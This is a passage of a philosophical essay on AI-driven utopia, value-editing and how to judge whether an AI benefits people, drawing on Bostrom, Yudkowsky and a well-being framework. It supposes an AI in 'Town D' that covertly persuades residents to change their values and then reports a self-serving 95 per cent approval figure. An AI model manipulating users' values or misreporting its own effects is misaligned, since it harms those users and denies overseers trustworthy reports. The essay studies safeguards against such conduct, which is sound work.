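In his later book *Deep Utopia* (2024), Bostrom considered people who deliberately alter their own reactions. In a review also titled *Deep Utopia*, Hammerton (2024) describes the book's setting as a world where AI does almost everything better than we can, tiny robots exercise our bodies while we sleep, and brain editing replaces study. According to The Independent, people in what Bostrom calls a "plastic" utopia can also configure their mental states however they like.

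People in such a world need never feel bored or useless. But as the blogger Scott Alexander points out in *Book Review*, they might feel happy and full of purpose and still be mistaken. For readers who regard engineered bliss as cheating, Bostrom offers more demanding alternatives. People could contemplate great art with enhanced understanding, play games whose rules forbid shortcuts (such as carrying the ball to the hole in golf), or do something because a friend wants them to do it themselves.

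Alexander finds some of these solutions gimmicky, such as a pledge to be miserable unless a friend climbs Everest. Hammerton's more basic complaint is that Bostrom suggests rich experiences might make up for a loss of meaning without saying how to weigh one against the other, so we can't tell whether the exchange is worth making.

People who edit their own minds differ from the residents of Town D because they know about the changes and approve of them beforehand. But a series of edits can go wrong even if the person approves of each one. Suppose a pianist removes her stage fright, and then her need for applause. Since she no longer needs to impress anyone, she removes her preference for difficult music, and ends up content to play one note all day. She approved of each edit before making it, but at the start she would have refused the whole series. If we ask her earlier self whether she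 is better off, the answer depends on which earlier self we ask.

Some minds have no earlier self to consult. *Deep Utopia* includes a story, which Alexander retells, about a rich man who leaves his fortune to his space heater. The trustees don't know how to benefit something without preferences, so they connect it to an AI and gradually give it a mind. A character later wonders what the trustees should have done if the heater had asked to be disconnected at the beginning. Any approval the heater eventually gives depends on a process the trustees chose.

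### When the AI supplies the verdict

Only a very capable AI could work out what a whole population would want if informed, and it might be the same system that shaped those people. Suppose the AI in Town D reports that 95 per cent of residents would approve of their lives if fully informed. It had already persuaded the residents, and to reach that figure it also chose which facts were relevant and predicted how people would react to them. A bias at any of these stages could produce that result, and we could not detect it from the figure alone.

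Yudkowsky noticed one form of this circularity. We cannot define wisdom as whatever we would call wisdom if we were wiser, because we would need the definition before we could start. He proposed starting with something more definite, such as knowing more and thinking faster. The AI would ask what people improved in those ways would count as wisdom, then ask the same question about people who are wiser by that definition. The question in each round is a factual one about what certain people would say.

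Judging outcomes by what improved people would approve of avoids the circular definition, but it can still give a wrong answer. An AI with a biased picture of human growth might predict that improved people would approve of the bias. Yudkowsky allowed that different starting points might lead to different final versions, each best by its own standard.

We can test the AI's predictions in small cases. Suppose it predicts that Town C residents who learn the truth will rate their lives at 8 on average. Independent researchers could tell 200 randomly chosen volunteers what their neighbours think of them, let the shock pass, and ask them to rate their lives. If the average is 5, we should not trust the system's claims about the other residents. But we can't run this test on predictions about what people would want after 50 more years of learning and argument, which would be the most useful predictions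 and the ones whose errors are hardest to find.

Yudkowsky also considered appointing a "Last Judge", a tolerant, broad-minded person who would see the predicted outcome and could only approve or veto it. Yudkowsky would let programmers switch the system off, but not steer it towards results they preferred. He took the veto seriously because he conceded that a selfish 80 per cent of humanity might use the system to disenfranchise everyone else.

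A Last Judge could veto an improvement as easily as a disaster, though, because the judge would hold the values of an earlier time. Yudkowsky imagined showing the America of 2000 to Americans in 1800. Even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage, and some might have wondered whether ending slavery was wise if it led there. The judge would also have to rely on the AI's description of the future, unless someone else could check it.

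### Safeguards that do not depend on the AI's verdict

No safeguard works equally well in all four towns. Disclosure would help most in Town C. In Town D, the 60 could read a full record of how the AI persuaded them and still be glad it did. It would be better to disclose the persuasion before it began, when residents could still refuse it.

Reversibility helps in Town B if people can stop taking the drug. A change of values is harder to undo because it may also remove any wish to undo it. An AI could offer to restore the ambitions of Town D's residents, but the offer would do little good if nobody wanted to accept it. A trial period with a fixed end would be safer because each person would return to her old state before deciding whether to make the change permanent.

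But people sometimes have reasons to make a choice irreversible. In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom briefly suggests zones where no machine will come to the rescue, so that a climber can face real danger. Alexander asks what should happen if the climber falls into a crevasse and begs for help. Honouring the original choice would let the climber die while pleading to live, but a guaranteed rescue would remove the risk the climber wanted.

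The ability to contest what an AI does is a weak protection if it depends on complaints, because deceived people rarely complain. An independent body could instead examine randomly chosen cases, including those of satisfied users. It would need funding that the AI's developer could not withdraw and access to the system's records.

Comparison groups deal more directly with the problem that an AI can influence the people who judge it. Suppose ten towns receive an AI service now and ten similar towns receive it in two years. Before the second group gets it, some people from each group could live in the other group's towns for a month and then say which life they would choose. If each group preferred its own towns, familiarity might be the reason. If both preferred the towns with AI, it would be harder to dismiss their preference as a product of the AI's influence, though the visitors to those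 towns would have been exposed to it for a month.

Few studies offer a good comparison between people who use AI and people who don't. In *Optimising for Flourishing*, Ruan, Teubner and Bremen (2026) discuss a trial that compared ways of using a chatbot, such as text and voice, but had no group without a chatbot. They note that the three-week study of flattery by Ibrahim and colleagues did include people who used no AI, but mainly reported the difference between flattering and neutral versions. Comparing two chatbots can show which is worse, but not whether people would be better off using neither.

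Ruan and colleagues propose judging AI by human flourishing instead of by how much people use it. Their framework covers physical, emotional, financial, relational, spiritual and planetary well-being. It combines what people say about their lives with records of what they do and how they live. They want to prevent gains in one area from hiding serious losses in another. Suppose Town B scores 6 out of 10 in all six areas, and the drug then raises emotional well-being to 10 but lowers relational well-being to 3. The average rises from 6 to about 6.2, but the town fails if every area must score at least 4.

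This framework combines an objective list with people's own reports, and it would be harder for an AI to satisfy by persuasion alone. As with other objective lists, a weakness is that someone has to choose the items and their weights. Ruan and colleagues want these choices made democratically, and they also want independent validation. They acknowledge that nobody has yet tested the framework in a field trial.

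They also say it is not ready to serve as an AI's reward, yet they discuss building measures of flourishing into AI systems' goals. Doing that would bring back the problem of the sponsor and the electrodes, because one of the things they measure is how people feel. The measures are safer as an outside check. A developer could keep them out of training and let independent researchers collect them.

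A useful assistant can hardly avoid influencing people's values, since even an honest answer about a career may change what someone wants. A stricter limit that forbade an AI to change the values by which people will later judge it would therefore be hard to follow. A more practical rule would prohibit hidden persuasion and rewarding a system for changing what its users value. Developers would also have to check for unintended changes, because a system might still learn to cause them when rewarded for something else.

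### Paternalism and moral growth

All these methods let someone say that satisfied people are not doing as well as they think. Yudkowsky was wary of people having this power, because we are bad at guessing what others would want if they knew more, and too fond of interfering for their own good. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, he wrote, a friend should accept his answer. Yudkowsky made an exception for something as powerful as a genie, because warning Fred that his wish was deadly and then granting it would not help him.

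The residents of Town D do not seem to need that exception, since a modest life is not an emergency. We can leave them alone even if we doubt that their approval shows the AI benefited them. It would make sense to stop the AI from persuading the next town. Doing so requires much less confidence about what is good for people than forcing ambition on Town D's residents. Yudkowsky's preference for preventing over steering supports this distinction.

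Banning all influence would also be a mistake. Yudkowsky pointed out how recently Black Americans had to ride at the back of the bus, and he expected later generations to find some of our own customs just as shocking. People abandon such customs partly because others influence them, through argument but also through friendship, example and shame. If we always judged changes in people's values by the values they held before, we would have to count much of this moral progress as a loss.

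An AI might encourage similar progress, for instance by helping a prejudiced man understand his neighbours' lives. But a persuasive person affects only a few people, who also hear from others, while a single AI could push a billion people in the same direction and leave few who disagree. Competing systems from different makers would reduce this danger, unless similar training gave them all the same habits.

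Yudkowsky worried that people might stop thinking for themselves if they could ask an AI what their wiser selves would say. He therefore wanted the system to help without arguing or displaying its reasoning. This would protect people's independence but also weaken it, because they can't challenge reasoning they never see. A compromise would be to let independent auditors inspect the reasoning, and to tell everyone else what the AI has done to influence them but not what it predicts they would eventually believe.
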